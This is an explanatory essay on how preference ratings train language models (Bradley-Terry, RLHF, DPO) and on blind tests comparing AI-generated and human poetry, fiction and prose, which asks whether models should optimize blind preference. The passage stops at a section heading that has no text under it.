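# What preference-trained models should optimize when audiences prefer AI-generated work

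## The question and how preference ratings become a training signal

In early 2026, 54 percent of the more than 86,000 people who took a New York Times quiz preferred short AI-written passages to passages by published authors, according to SmarterX's *54% of Readers Preferred the Machine*, a post on a company blog. This was a blind preference, a choice or rating that people make without being told who or what produced the work. The companies that build language models train them on similar choices, in which a person sees two outputs and picks one. Should developers train models to win more blind choices, or to serve some other preference, such as the one a reader would hold after learning the source, or after living with the book for a year? The answer depends partly on how training uses these choices.

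### From text predictor to assistant

Every preference-trained language model starts as a base model. Developers train a large neural network on enormous amounts of text to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word). The resulting model can only produce plausible continuations of text. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), a textbook still under revision in November 2026, gives the example of the prompt "What is the capital of France?" A base model might continue with questions about the capitals of Germany and Italy, because a list of questions is a reasonable way to continue the prompt.

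Post-training covers the later stages that turn this text predictor into an assistant. In instruction fine-tuning, the model imitates example answers until it reliably responds to requests. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a program checks the model's answers to problems that have a right answer, such as sums, and training reinforces the correct ones. Preference training uses people's comparisons of outputs, and Lambert describes its effect as largely on style and on subtle preferences that are hard to quantify. It therefore matters most for poems and stories. No program can check whether a poem is right, so people's comparisons are the obvious source of a standard.

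In each comparison, a rater reads a prompt and two responses and marks which response is better, often on a graded scale from "A is much better" to "B is much better". Developers commonly discard the grades and keep only a "chosen" and a "rejected" response. They rely on comparisons because people find it far easier to tell a good answer from a bad one than to write a good one. The number of comparisons can be modest. OpenAI used comparisons on about 33,000 prompts for InstructGPT, the 2022 model whose training method many later developers copied.

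The rater can be a person or an AI model. Lambert estimates that one human comparison costs a dollar or more, sometimes over ten, while an AI judgment costs less than a cent. AI judges are consistent but systematically biased, including toward their own writing, while human ratings are noisier but less biased. The leading companies still treat human ratings as a competitive advantage and do not publish how they combine the two. The "human preference" used in training may therefore be partly an AI model's estimate of what people prefer.

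### Turning choices into scores

During training a model writes far more text than any group of raters could read. A reward model stands in for them. It is usually a language model that developers have altered to output a single number for a prompt and a response, and they adjust it until its numbers predict the choices that raters made. The link between numbers and choices is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952:

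$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma(r_A - r_B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

Here $r_A$ and $r_B$ are the scores of two responses to the same prompt, and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which converts any number into a probability between 0 and 1. Suppose story A scores 1.5 and story B scores 0.5. The difference is 1, and $\sigma(1)$ is about 0.73, so the model predicts that raters will pick A in about 73 of 100 comparisons. Scores of 101.5 and 100.5 would give the same prediction, because the prediction depends only on the difference. Conversely, a 54 percent preference corresponds to a small score difference of about 0.16.

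To fit the reward model, developers minimize the loss $-\log \sigma(r_{\text{chosen}} - r_{\text{rejected}})$, averaged over all recorded pairs. With the scores above, each vote for A has a loss of 0.31 and each vote for B has a loss of 1.31. If enough raters choose B, training will narrow the gap between the two scores and eventually reverse their order.

All of this assumes that every response can be placed on a single scale, so if A usually beats B and B usually beats C, then A must usually beat C. *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (2026) identifies this as a restriction built into the standard method. Readers might violate it by preferring a funny story to a sad one, the sad one to a strange one, and the strange one to the funny one. No three scores can reproduce that pattern. The fitted scores would also be the same whether every reader chose A with probability 0.73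 or 73 percent of readers loved A and the rest couldn't stand it.

### Training against the scores

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the language model writes responses, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the language model to make high-scoring responses more likely. If developers did only this, it would go wrong. The reward model is an estimate, and a sufficiently hard search against an estimate turns up text that scores well and reads terribly. Lambert's list of symptoms includes endless repetition and sudden switches of language. Developers therefore charge the model for moving away from where it started, and the full objective is

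$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D,\; y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)$$

The goal is to find the model with the highest expected reward, minus β times its Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence from the starting model. This second term is called the KL penalty. The symbol $\pi$ stands for the model in training, which assigns probabilities to responses $y$ to a prompt $x$ drawn from a collection $D$. The reference $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of the starting model, which has usually already been through instruction fine-tuning. The KL divergence measures how far the trained model has moved from the reference. For each response the trained model generates, we divide its probability under the trained model by its probability under the reference, then average the logarithm of that ratio across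 responses. The divergence is zero when the two models are identical and rises steeply when the trained model favours text that the reference would almost never produce.

A simple example shows the effect of β. Suppose the starting model opens a story in one of two ways, equally often, and the reward model scores one opening a full point above the other. Moving to a 90-10 split in favor of the higher-scoring opening raises the expected reward by 0.4 and gives a divergence of about 0.37. At β = 0.1, the penalty is less than 0.04, so most of the gain remains. At β = 1, the penalty cancels nearly all of the gain, and a milder split of about 73-27 does better.

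This objective has an exact solution, which Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, use to study why trained models repeat themselves:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

In the ideal trained model, each response's probability is its probability under the starting model multiplied by a factor that grows with its reward. When β is small, this factor can turn a slight average preference into a dominant pattern in the model's responses. The method cannot give any probability to a response that had none under the starting model, however high its reward would be.

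Direct preference optimization (DPO), which appeared in May 2023, uses the same equation in reverse, to compute the rewards from the best model instead of the best model from the rewards. The reward of a response equals $\beta \log\big(\pi(y \mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big)$ plus a term that depends only on the prompt, which cancels when two responses to the same prompt are compared. Developers can therefore skip the separate reward model. They put this expression into the Bradley-Terry formula and adjust the language model directly, so that chosen responses gain probability relative to rejected ones. DPO takes less compute and is simpler to run, and Meta used it for Llama 3 Instruct. In its basic form, it learns from a fixed set of response pairs, whereas RLHF keeps scoring new output. Both methods assume that each response has a single score and that people's choices are noisy measurements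 of it.

### The argument for optimizing blind preference

Put the quiz result next to this machinery and a simple case for carrying on suggests itself:

1. Audiences who do not know the source prefer model output.
2. Such a preference shows which work is better for them.
3. Training on the preference delivers more of what they preferred.
4. What is better for each reader separately is better for audiences together.

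Therefore models should optimize blind preference.

Few people would endorse the argument in exactly this form, but parts of it are widely accepted. *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback* (2023) lists, among the field's unstated assumptions, the idea that pairwise preferences can serve as a basis for human values. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Tan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) describe a broader view that they call preferentist. On this view, an AI system serves one person well by satisfying that person's preferences as fully as possible, and serves many people well by doing the same for the sum of their preferences. Tan and colleagues reject both theses, which closely resemble premises 2 and 4.

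Premise 1 is a count of readers' preferences, and the argument depends on it less than its position suggests. If 54 percent of readers had preferred the novelists, premises 2 to 4 would still recommend training on blind preference, arguably with more urgency, since the models would have further to go. The finding is encouraging, though, because models already trained with preference ratings write things that many readers like, which looks like a reason to continue.

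The main philosophical question is whether premise 2 is true. In its favour, readers are the obvious authorities on what they enjoy, and hiding the author's name removes prejudice for or against the author. If a reader's unprejudiced choice doesn't show what is good for that reader, it is fair to ask whose judgment would. Against it, a choice between two paragraphs may take seconds and may reflect which one was easier to read. More fundamentally, Tan and colleagues argue that people construct their preferences from reasons and values, often on the spot, so a recorded choice is evidence about those values but can be poor evidence. Premise 2 will seem nearly trivial to someone who thinks preferences are basic, but someone who thinks they come from hurried reasoning will want to know how good that reasoning was.

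Premise 3 is an engineering claim, and it can fail even with perfect ratings. The reward model may learn to reward a feature that merely correlates with what readers liked, or optimization may increase a good quality until it is no longer good. Premise 4 can fail even if the other three hold. For example, a million readers might each get a slightly better story than they would otherwise have read, but nearly the same story as everyone else.

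The word "should" in the conclusion also depends on the assumption that training ought to aim to benefit audiences, ahead of any competing claim such as the interests of working writers. Someone could accept all four premises and still object to this assumption.

### Two kinds of comparison

The evidence for premise 1 doesn't match the training that the conclusion recommends. Blind tests compare AI work with human work, while preference training usually compares one model output with another. Lambert explains that models phrase things differently, so ratings work best when they concern text from the model being trained or a closely related one, but concedes that the evidence for this is thinly documented. There are exceptions: *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025), which covers a family of models widely used to generate images, mentions curated responses as a source of pairs, alongside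 a model's own generations and snapshots from different stages of training. But the typical "chosen" response was preferred to another output from the same model or a different one, so the label means only that it was the better of the two, and both may have been bad.

In the Bradley-Terry formula, predictions depend only on the differences between scores. If raters compare model outputs only with each other, adding the same constant to all the outputs' scores changes no predictions, so the ratings don't determine how the outputs score relative to human writing. A blind test in which AI passages beat human ones 54 percent of the time suggests that the AI passages score about 0.16 higher on average. But it doesn't show which of two AI passages is better, and preference training requires that information.

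The blind tests bear on training only if three conditions hold. First, the quality that makes readers prefer AI work to human work must vary among model outputs, and raters must reward it. Suppose readers preferred the AI passages because they were clearer. Two drafts from the same model are probably both clear, so the rater will choose between them on some other basis, perhaps length or warmth, and training will produce more of that. Second, raters must have tastes similar to the audience's. They are often paid workers following written instructions, and Lambert considers it an open question whether their ratings reflect the instructions or their own preferences. Third, raters must read under conditions similar to those of the blind tests. FlowingData (2026) observed that the quiz passages were too short to require sustained coherence, but a rater of whole stories or a reader of novels would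 surely notice whether the writing stayed coherent.

Knowledge of the source also works differently in the two settings. A rater who chats with a model and then chooses between two of its replies knows that a machine wrote both. If that knowledge lowers the rater's opinion of each reply by the same amount, the amount cancels in the subtraction $r_A - r_B$ and does not affect the training data. A uniform dislike of AI authorship therefore has no effect on ordinary preference training, whether or not anyone intended this.

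Developers could close the gap by putting human passages into the training pairs. But if they labelled those pairs using the quiz results, the machine's passage would be the chosen one slightly more often than not. DPO would then nudge the model towards what it already writes and away from the novelists' writing, which would be odd given that the quiz was nearly a tie.

A more useful design would run the same blind test twice against the same human works, once with the model before preference training and once with it after. If a larger share of readers chose the model's work the second time, that would be evidence that preference training had moved the model towards what audiences choose. A single test comparing the finished model with a novelist cannot separate the effects of preference training from what the model had already learned from novels.

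## What blind tests of AI-generated and human work have found

The best-known evidence for premise 1, the claim that audiences who do not know the source prefer model output, is a poetry experiment that used a model now several generations old. Porter and Machery (2024), in *AI-generated poetry is indistinguishable from human-written poetry*, asked ChatGPT-3.5 for short poems in the style of ten English-language poets, including Chaucer, Shakespeare, Dickinson, T. S. Eliot and Plath. They used the first five poems it produced for each poet, regardless of quality, and compared them with five real poems by the same poet, avoiding the poet's most popular work.

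In the first experiment, 1,634 people each read the ten poems for one poet and judged which were real. They were right 46.6 percent of the time, slightly worse than chance, and over 16,340 judgments that shortfall is very unlikely to be luck. So readers could perceive some difference between human and AI-generated poems, but they drew the wrong conclusion from it. The five poems they least often judged to be human work were all by human poets.

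The second experiment bears directly on premise 1. A new group of 696 people rated ten poems, five by AI and five by human poets, on fourteen qualities such as beauty, wit, imagery and overall quality, using seven-point scales. Porter and Machery told some of them that a human poet had written every poem, told others that AI had, and told the rest nothing. The AI poems scored 1.05 points higher on overall quality and 1.17 points higher on rhythm, and each AI poem scored higher than every human poem on overall quality. Originality was the only one of the fourteen qualities on which the AI poems had no clear lead. People who thought AI had written the poems rated their overall quality 0.81 points lower than did people who thought poets had written them.

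These averages pool all three groups, so most of the ratings came from people who had been told something about the author, and half of what they were told was false. That shouldn't bias the comparison, because each label was applied to all ten poems. A bigger worry is that ten poems are too few to support a broad claim about poetry, however many people read them. When Porter and Machery used a statistical model that allowed for differences between individual poems, the human poems still scored lower on nine qualities by a strict test, with weaker evidence on four more.

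Davis (2024), in *ChatGPT's Poetry is Incompetent and Banal*, read the poems themselves and objected to the word "indistinguishable". Nearly all the AI poems keep a regular metre and rhyme in the same two or three patterns. A simple rule about stanzas and rhyme schemes identifies about 88 percent of the AI poems and 88 percent of the human ones, and Davis expects that people would do very well too if they saw five examples of each first. One of the "ChatGPT" poems turns out to be the opening of the *Canterbury Tales* with a few lines missing, so anyone who recognized Chaucer and answered "human" got it wrong. (That poem accounts for only about 1 percent of the judgments, too few to explain the result.)

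Davis and the experimenters agree that people liked the AI poems because they were easier to understand. When participants explained their guesses about authorship, they wrote some version of "doesn't make sense" 144 times about human poems and 29 times about AI poems. About 90 percent of the participants in the first experiment read poetry a few times a year or less, and Eliot didn't write for such readers. Davis suggests that Kipling, Housman or Dorothy Parker might have done better with them.

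The same thing can happen when humans wrote all the poems. In the 1920s the critic I. A. Richards gave students thirteen poems without naming the poets. By George Orwell's account, which Davis quotes, some students praised a bombastic poem by Alfred Noyes and recoiled from a sonnet by John Donne. Porter and Machery showed that people who seldom read poetry preferred easy verse by a 2023-era model to difficult verse by famous poets, which is a narrower finding than a preference for AI poetry over human poetry.

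### The New York Times quiz

The Times quiz of March 2026 used a much newer model, Claude Opus 4.5, and mostly prose. According to the instructions quoted in the blog post *AI or Humans?* (2026), the newspaper had the model choose a good passage by a human author and write a rival version in "its own voice". Readers saw five such pairs and picked the passage they preferred in each. The human authors were Cormac McCarthy, Ursula K. Le Guin, Carl Sagan, Hilary Mantel and Elizabeth Bishop. All are accomplished writers, but the model chose which of their passages to compete with. As the blog post points out, not all of those passages are especially good, and readers of American poetry would probably recognize the Bishop.

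The forum post *[Hot take] Problems with AI prose* reports that readers chose the AI passage 50 percent of the time against McCarthy, 49 against Le Guin, 65 against Sagan, 44 against Mantel and 48 against Bishop. The average is about 51 percent of choices, but SmarterX reported 54 percent. The SmarterX figure may instead be the share of readers who chose the AI passage in at least three of the five pairs. At the rates in the post, that share would be about 52 percent if each reader's choices were independent. The two figures may also come from different days.

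Preference training works on choices, so the lower number is the relevant one. It corresponds to a Bradley-Terry score difference of only about 0.05, instead of 0.16. The AI's lead also comes entirely from the Sagan pair, without which its average drops to just under 48 percent. Sampling error is negligible with more than 86,000 readers, so their preference for Mantel over the AI is as real as their preference for the AI over Sagan. The uncertainty is in how well five pairs represent literature, and how well people who take a newspaper quiz about AI represent readers.

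The usual complaint about the quiz is that short fragments reward polish and give a writer no chance to show anything else. FlowingData guessed that longer passages would favour human writers, at least for now. However, only the human passages were fragments, and writing meant to stand alone has an advantage over an excerpt from a book. McCarthy's passage is a few lines from a character's speech about war, written for someone who has been reading the novel. The AI passage is a complete short scene in which a boy asks his grandfather why the old church has no roof and gets an answer, and it ends with a rueful generalization.

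This can't be the whole explanation, because Sagan's passage is a complete thought and did worst. It may just have been a weak choice. The forum poster, who strongly preferred the human writer in all five pairs, also found Sagan's passage the least impressive of the human ones.

### Whole stories

In *Do readers prefer AI-generated Italian short stories?*, Farrell (2026) tested complete stories rather than fragments. In January 2025, twenty volunteers at a public library in northern Italy read three stories of roughly 1,300 to 1,800 words each. Alberto Moravia had published one in 1954, and ChatGPT-4o had written the other two from prompts designed to emulate the plot and style of Moravia's story. Farrell did not mention AI to the readers beforehand. On a scale from 0 to 10, the eighteen people who rated all three gave Moravia's story an average of 6.83 and the AI stories 7.33 and 7.42. Moravia's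 story also received the fewest first places, with six compared to nine and seven for the AI stories, ties allowed.

With so few readers, each average is uncertain by about half a point, so Farrell's result is compatible with a tie. It does make a strong preference for Moravia unlikely, at least among library-goers in that town. In their comments, readers associated the AI stories with the Italian writers Cesare Pavese and Italo Calvino, while Moravia reminded one of them of a contemporary English novelist, apparently Nick Hornby. The library readers, who were looking for a good story, didn't mention the grammatical errors and English-sounding constructions that translators and translation students had pointed out in Farrell's earlier experiments while looking for signs of a machine.

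Asano and Bastos (2026), in *How Creative is AI writing?*, recruited a more demanding audience of 58 people with backgrounds in creative writing or Japanese literature. Each participant read the first halves of 25 Japanese stories, all by human writers, and ranked four endings to each:

- the author's original ending;
- an ending that ChatGPT-4 wrote from the first half alone;
- an ending that ChatGPT-4 wrote from a detailed prompt, which included the role of an experienced fiction writer;
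- an ending that the author and ChatGPT-4 produced together.

A first-place ranking earned 10 points and a last-place ranking earned 1. Per story, the collaborative endings averaged 5.8 points, the originals 5.6, the carefully prompted endings 5.4 and the unguided ones 5.2. The only clear difference was between the collaborative and unguided endings. These readers showed no preference for the machine's endings over the author's, and no clear preference for the author's when the prompt was good. The original endings received both the most favorable and the most unfavorable judgments, whereas few readers loved or hated the collaborative endings.

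The model probably benefited from starting with a voice, characters and a situation that a person had already invented. It probably also helped that the model was compared with professional and amateur authors who had won minor awards, and who were easier to match than Moravia.

*I, ChatGPT*, by Appel, Malecki and colleagues, compared AI stories with an even weaker human benchmark. The researchers gave 100 German students fifty minutes to write an entertaining story of up to 400 words for course credit, and gave GPT-3.5 the same 100 topics. Then 380 people each read one of the 200 stories, and the survey didn't mention AI until the end. Readers enjoyed the AI stories and the students' stories almost equally (4.94 and 4.89 out of 7), and the two groups also tied on how novel and thought-provoking readers found them. The students' stories were slightly more absorbing (4.90 against 4.65), which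 the researchers attribute to the students' more frequent use of "I" and other personal pronouns.

GPT-3.5 beat T. S. Eliot but only drew with undergraduates, who wrote to entertain and were easier to follow than Eliot. A famous writer isn't necessarily a strong opponent when the judges are general readers, because they don't see the writer's name, and the qualities that made the writer famous may count against the work.

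Appel and colleagues cite an experiment by Raffloer and Green in which readers enjoyed AI-written romance and science fiction more than stories by graduate students. In *Study finds readers rate AI-written stories higher*, Mehrotra (2026) reports a similar preference that disappeared when readers learned who had written each story.

### When readers can tell

A test is less blind when readers suspect that some of the text is AI-generated. People who take a quiz about AI and human writing know that one passage in each pair comes from a machine, so they can try to guess which. Most of the library readers in Italy had no reason to guess, but one, who regularly checked students' work for AI use, identified both AI stories.

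In *Is Human-Like Text Liked by Humans?*, Wang, Xing and colleagues (2025) tested how well people at their best can tell AI-generated text from human writing. They recruited 19 native speakers of nine languages, all students or researchers in language technology with experience of AI text. Across 16 collections of everyday writing, including news, encyclopedia entries, student essays and tweets, the participants identified the source correctly 87.6 percent of the time on average. They made no errors on some collections, but did about as well as guessing on Vietnamese Wikipedia entries and Arabic tweets. They relied on signs such as a lack of concrete names and numbers, missing cultural detail, formulaic structure and tidy bullet points. When the researchers prompted the models to avoid these features, accuracy fell to 72.5 percent.

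Ten annotators then chose their favourite texts on six of the collections. Each time, they could choose one human text, either of two machine texts (one from the original prompt and one from the improved prompt), or none of them. Someone picking at random among the three texts would choose a machine text two thirds of the time. The annotators chose the human text about half the time, which is a fairly strong preference for it. On the collections where detection was harder, they chose machine text in at least two thirds of cases, which is roughly what indifference would produce. Wang and colleagues conclude that people tend to favour machine text when they can't identify the source, but they overlook that annotators had two machine texts to choose from and only one human text.

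Detection and preference were linked, however, among the three people who judged Russian news. The one who identified every source correctly preferred the human articles, and the two with middling accuracy preferred the machine's. Three people are too few to show whether recognizing the source influenced preference. Readers may recognize the human text and favour it out of loyalty, or a careful reader may notice both the source and the flaws in the machine's articles.

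In *What do "which is A.I.?" quizzes tell us?*, Read suspects that people in blind tests often guess from the style which passage is human, then prefer it because they want to prefer human writing. On this account, Porter and Machery's readers liked the smooth poems because they mistook smoothness for a human trait. Porter and Machery instead propose that readers like a poem first and then assume that a person wrote it.

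Read's account doesn't easily explain the second poetry experiment, where the AI poems were rated higher even though most of the ratings came from people who had been told, correctly or not, who wrote them. It also doesn't easily explain the results from Farrell and from Appel and colleagues, whose readers had little reason to think about AI. It may still explain part of the Times result, since everyone there knew a machine was competing.

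### Pictures, advertisements and other short work

Blind tests of pictures give premise 1 some further support. In *Understanding how personality traits, experiences, and attitudes shape negative bias*, participants couldn't reliably tell AI images from human ones, and they liked the AI images more and felt more positive emotions viewing them. The researchers chose the human images, and a different selection might have done better. Scott Alexander's informal 2024 image quiz had results similar to those of the Times quiz, according to Read.

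According to Farrell's summary, Zhang and Gosline found in 2023 that people judged advertising content from AI, and human content that AI had improved, to be better than content from human experts alone. In the more recent *Can ChatGPT write better scientific titles?*, 21 raters compared the published titles of 50 medical papers in leading journals with AI alternatives. They chose the AI title in 61.8 percent of 1,049 comparisons, and 16 of the 21 raters preferred the AI titles overall.

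That lead is larger than the AI's lead in the Times quiz, which makes sense because a title has a narrow purpose that clear, smooth writing serves well. Few people want an advertisement or a title to be strange. None of this evidence covers music, and a preference for clear titles or AI pictures is weak evidence about songs, in which a singer's voice may matter as much as the words or the tune.

### What moves the result

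The tests of writing differ in nearly every respect that could affect the outcome:

| Test | Human side | AI side | Readers | Result without labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Porter and Machery | Less popular poems by famous poets | GPT-3.5, first attempts | 696 people, some told an author | AI ahead by 1.05 points out of 7 (all groups pooled) |
| New York Times quiz | Excerpts from five well-known authors | Claude Opus 4.5 | More than 86,000 quiz-takers | AI won about 51% of choices |
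| Farrell | One Moravia story | ChatGPT-4o, imitating it | 18 library visitors | AI ahead by 0.5 to 0.6 points out of 10, within chance |
| Asano and Bastos | Endings by professional and amateur authors | ChatGPT-4, with and without a detailed prompt | 58 people with writing or literature backgrounds | No clear AI lead |
| Appel and colleagues | Stories by 100 students | GPT-3.5 | 380 people recruited online | Equal enjoyment; students more absorbing |
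| Wang and colleagues | Everyday texts | Several models | 10 language-technology specialists | Human text chosen about half the time, out of three texts |

Human work can also do worse in these tests for reasons other than the difficulty of the task. In *Detecting the corruption of online questionnaires by artificial intelligence*, people compared ten pairs of texts and saw no difference in quality in six of them. They rated the AI text higher in three, where the human text was informal, with typos and unfinished sentences. Wang and colleagues compared human and machine answers to emotional questions from a Chinese website. Three of four annotators preferred the machine's answers, partly because some of the people on the website had been mean-spirited. This result is weak evidence of how the machine's answers would compare with those of kinder people.

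Prompting can reverse a result. *Empathy Toward Artificial Intelligence Versus Human Experiences and the Role of Transparency* describes an experiment in which readers felt less empathy for ready-made ChatGPT stories (average 3.83) than for human ones (4.01). When ChatGPT wrote a new story based on one the reader had supplied, readers felt more empathy for the ChatGPT stories (4.30) than for the human ones (3.96). But the human stories in that comparison came from an existing collection, so only the ChatGPT stories were tailored to the reader. A human writer with the same information might have scored higher than ChatGPT. The result is still relevant to premise 1, because a model, unlike a novelist, can write to order for every reader.

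The side that chooses the samples also has an advantage. Porter and Machery used the model's first attempts, which makes its lead more impressive. In the Times quiz the model chose the human passages, and in the Japanese study an author reworked the collaborative endings before anyone ranked them. None of these tests varied length while holding the rest constant, so it is only a guess that longer work would favour people. Farrell's stories ran to well over a thousand words without readers detecting the AI, which counts a little against that guess, though a novel is fifty times longer.

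### How far premise 1 holds

Premise 1 holds for general readers judging short verse, at least when the alternative is difficult poetry. For prose, most of the evidence doesn't show a clear preference. General readers like short AI fiction about as much as human fiction, whether the human author is a student or Hilary Mantel, with small leads in either direction depending on the author. Outside poetry, AI's clearest lead in the written comparisons is for scientific titles. The evidence on pictures also favors AI, but it depends heavily on which human pictures the researchers chose.

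Most of the controlled experiments used models from 2023 and 2024, and a current model would probably do better. The Times quiz is a reason for some caution about how much better, since a considerably stronger model only reached a near-tie with excellent writers. But those writers were much stronger competition than the students GPT-3.5 faced, so the two results can't be compared directly.

The premise that audiences prefer AI-generated work is weakest for trained readers. Asano and Bastos's participants ranked the unguided AI endings last and couldn't distinguish the better-prompted ones from the originals. Chakrabarty and colleagues found that writers with graduate training rejected prompted AI prose that general readers liked. That claim therefore needs to specify an audience before anyone can use it to train a model.

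## What a quick blind comparison measures, and whose taste it records

Premise 2 is that a blind preference shows which work is better for the person who chose it. In most blind tests, that person has never seen the text, reads it once and decides within minutes. Their answer depends partly on the text and partly on how that one reading went.

### Ease of reading, felt as liking

In psychology, processing fluency is the ease with which someone takes in a word, sentence or picture. Reber, Schwarz and Winkielman (2004), in *Processing Fluency and Aesthetic Pleasure*, proposed that the more fluently people process an object, the more they like it. On their account, symmetry, clear contrast, repetition and typical examples please us because they are easy to take in. Ease feels slightly good, and since people seldom know where that feeling comes from, they attribute it to whatever they are looking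 at.

In a blind test, a reader might get two passages about the same event. The AI passage uses familiar phrases and explains what the character feels, so the reader never has to go back. The human passage leaves the feeling unstated and contains a sentence that only makes sense on a second reading, but the reader has no reason to reread it. They remember that the AI passage was easy to read and report that it was better written. A language model is well placed to win such comparisons because it is first trained to predict likely words, and likely words are easy to read.

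Ease of processing can't fully explain liking, however. *Aesthetic Pleasure versus Aesthetic Interest* (Graf and Landwehr, 2017) points to other research that links liking to features that are hard to process. According to WordDisk's *Processing fluency theory of aesthetic pleasure*, viewers who realize that a pattern is easy to process only because it is simple no longer count the ease in its favour. Similarly, a reader who has seen a racing heart in a few hundred student stories may recognize that the sentence is easy to read because it is familiar, and give it no credit for that.

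If a single quick reading favours easy text, longer reading should help text that is harder to read. *AI translation of literary texts is "fine"* (2026) describes a test in which avid fiction readers read 8,000 words of a book, about 25 to 30 pages, in a human and an AI translation. They preferred the human translation, although they struggled to tell which was which. The AI translation also varied more in quality within a book, which a short excerpt would hide. Translation is a different task from original writing, so this evidence is only suggestive.

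### Fifty authors and two groups of readers

The best evidence on how trained and general readers differ comes from an experiment by Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025), in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*. They chose 50 acclaimed authors, including Han Kang, Salman Rushdie and Margaret Atwood, and paid 28 writers from leading American master of fine arts (MFA) programs to imitate them. For each author, three writers received twenty sample excerpts, a description of the style and a summary of a real passage, and each wrote their own version of the passage in up to 450 words. This produced 150 human excerpts. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro received the same instructions and produced 50 excerpts each.

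For each of 30 living authors, the researchers also fine-tuned GPT-4o, training it further on that author's complete books. They cut the books into short excerpts, had GPT-4o summarize each one, and trained the model to turn the summary back into the excerpt. They left the test passage out of the training data. GPT-4o then corrected grammar and awkward phrasing in the fine-tuned model's output. The researchers describe no such clean-up of the human excerpts, so the model may have had a small advantage.

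The same 28 writers served as trained readers, though they never judged their own work, and 516 college-educated people from an online panel served as general readers. Together they made 10,920 blind choices between a human and an AI excerpt. Half the choices concerned which was better written, and half concerned which came closer to the original author's style. The results, as odds ratios and as the share of choices that went to the AI excerpt, were:

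| Comparison | Trained readers | General readers |
|---|---|---|
| Prompted AI, writing quality | 0.13 (27%) | 1.82 (57%) |
| Prompted AI, closeness to style | 0.16 (29%) | 1.06 (51%) |
| Fine-tuned AI, writing quality | 1.87 (58%) | 5.42 (70%) |
| Fine-tuned AI, closeness to style | 8.16 (74%) | 16.65 (80%) |

An odds ratio above 1 favours the AI and one below 1 favours the human, but these particular ratios look more dramatic than they are. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it doesn't happen. The statistical model counted every judgment twice, once for the AI excerpt and once for the human one, and compared the two odds. If readers choose the AI excerpt with probability $p$, the result is

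$$\text{OR} = \frac{p/(1-p)}{(1-p)/p} = \left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^2$$

The ratio is therefore the square of the ordinary odds. Chakrabarty and colleagues say that trained readers preferred human writing to prompted AI by a factor of six to eight. On quality, those readers chose the human excerpt 73 percent of the time, or a little under three to one. That is still a large preference, equal to a Bradley-Terry score difference of about 1, compared with at most 0.16 in the Times quiz.

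The models differed greatly, which the averages don't show. Trained readers chose Claude's prompted excerpts on quality 43 percent of the time, which is compatible with a tie, but chose GPT-4o's and Gemini's only 19 percent of the time. General readers liked GPT-4o's best, choosing them 62 percent of the time. Fine-tuning made a far bigger difference to trained readers, raising GPT-4o's share from 19 to 58 percent among them and from 62 to 70 percent among general readers.

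The results also varied by author. With both groups pooled, the fine-tuned model won 92 percent of quality comparisons for Cheryl Strayed and 49 percent for Kazuo Ishiguro. For Tony Tulathimutte it won 55 percent on quality but only 18 percent on style, so readers could find its prose well written without finding it similar to his.

The human-written passages were imitations by young MFA writers. The researchers left out the original authors' passages because readers might have recognized them or looked them up. So the fine-tuned model's 91 percent for Marilynne Robinson means readers preferred its writing to MFA writers' imitations of her, and nobody knows how it would do against Robinson's own writing.

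The conditions also favoured smooth prose. The researchers asked everyone judging quality to consider coherence, effectiveness and "fluency (natural and smooth writing)", so a general reader who rewarded smoothness was partly following instructions. They excluded people who spent less than 30 seconds on a comparison, which would remove random clickers but not skimmers, since two excerpts could run to 900 words.

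### How far readers agreed with each other

The two groups differed as much in their agreement as in their preferences. Chakrabarty and colleagues measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa:

$$\kappa = \frac{P - P_e}{1 - P_e}$$

Here $P$ is how often two readers of the same pair agree, and $P_e$ is how often they would agree by chance. A kappa of 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement. For the quality of prompted AI text, kappa was 0.41 among trained readers and 0.08 among general readers. Two trained readers would agree on a pair about 77 percent of the time, compared with 60 percent by chance, and two general readers would agree about 55 percent of the time, compared with 51 percent by chance. Chance agreement is higher for trained readers because they mostly chose the human excerpt. With fine-tuned text, kappa rose to 0.67 among trained readers but only to 0.12 among general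 readers.

Low agreement doesn't make the general readers' average unreliable, because with 2,850 choices, 57 percent is clearly more than half. But which pair a general reader saw made little difference to whether they picked the AI excerpt. Chakrabarty and colleagues attribute this to diverse tastes. It could equally mean that many people had no settled preference and went with a passing impression. Showing the same readers the same pairs a week later would help distinguish these explanations, because readers with stable tastes should choose the same excerpts both times.

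A single reward model trained on general readers' choices may not match any actual reader's taste, whether those readers have stable but different tastes or their choices are mostly noise. In the first case, the model will serve many of them badly. In the second, training will average out the noise and keep whatever slight tendency the readers share, which may be little more than a preference for easy text.

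Reports of such data can also make a preference look stronger than it was. *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (Chakrabarty and Dhillon, 2026) reports that trained readers preferred human writing to prompted AI writing 82.7 percent of the time, counting the majority vote of three readers as one decision. When each reader's choice is counted separately, the figure is 73 percent.

Preference training compares model outputs with each other, but nobody asked either group to choose between prompted and fine-tuned GPT-4o. The Bradley-Terry formula gives a rough estimate of how they would choose, based on how each version did against human writers. General readers would pick the fine-tuned version about 59 percent of the time and trained readers about 85 percent. The two versions covered different sets of authors, so these numbers could be some way off. By these estimates, both groups' ratings would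 push the model in the same direction, but the trained readers' ratings would push it much harder.

### Why the groups chose differently

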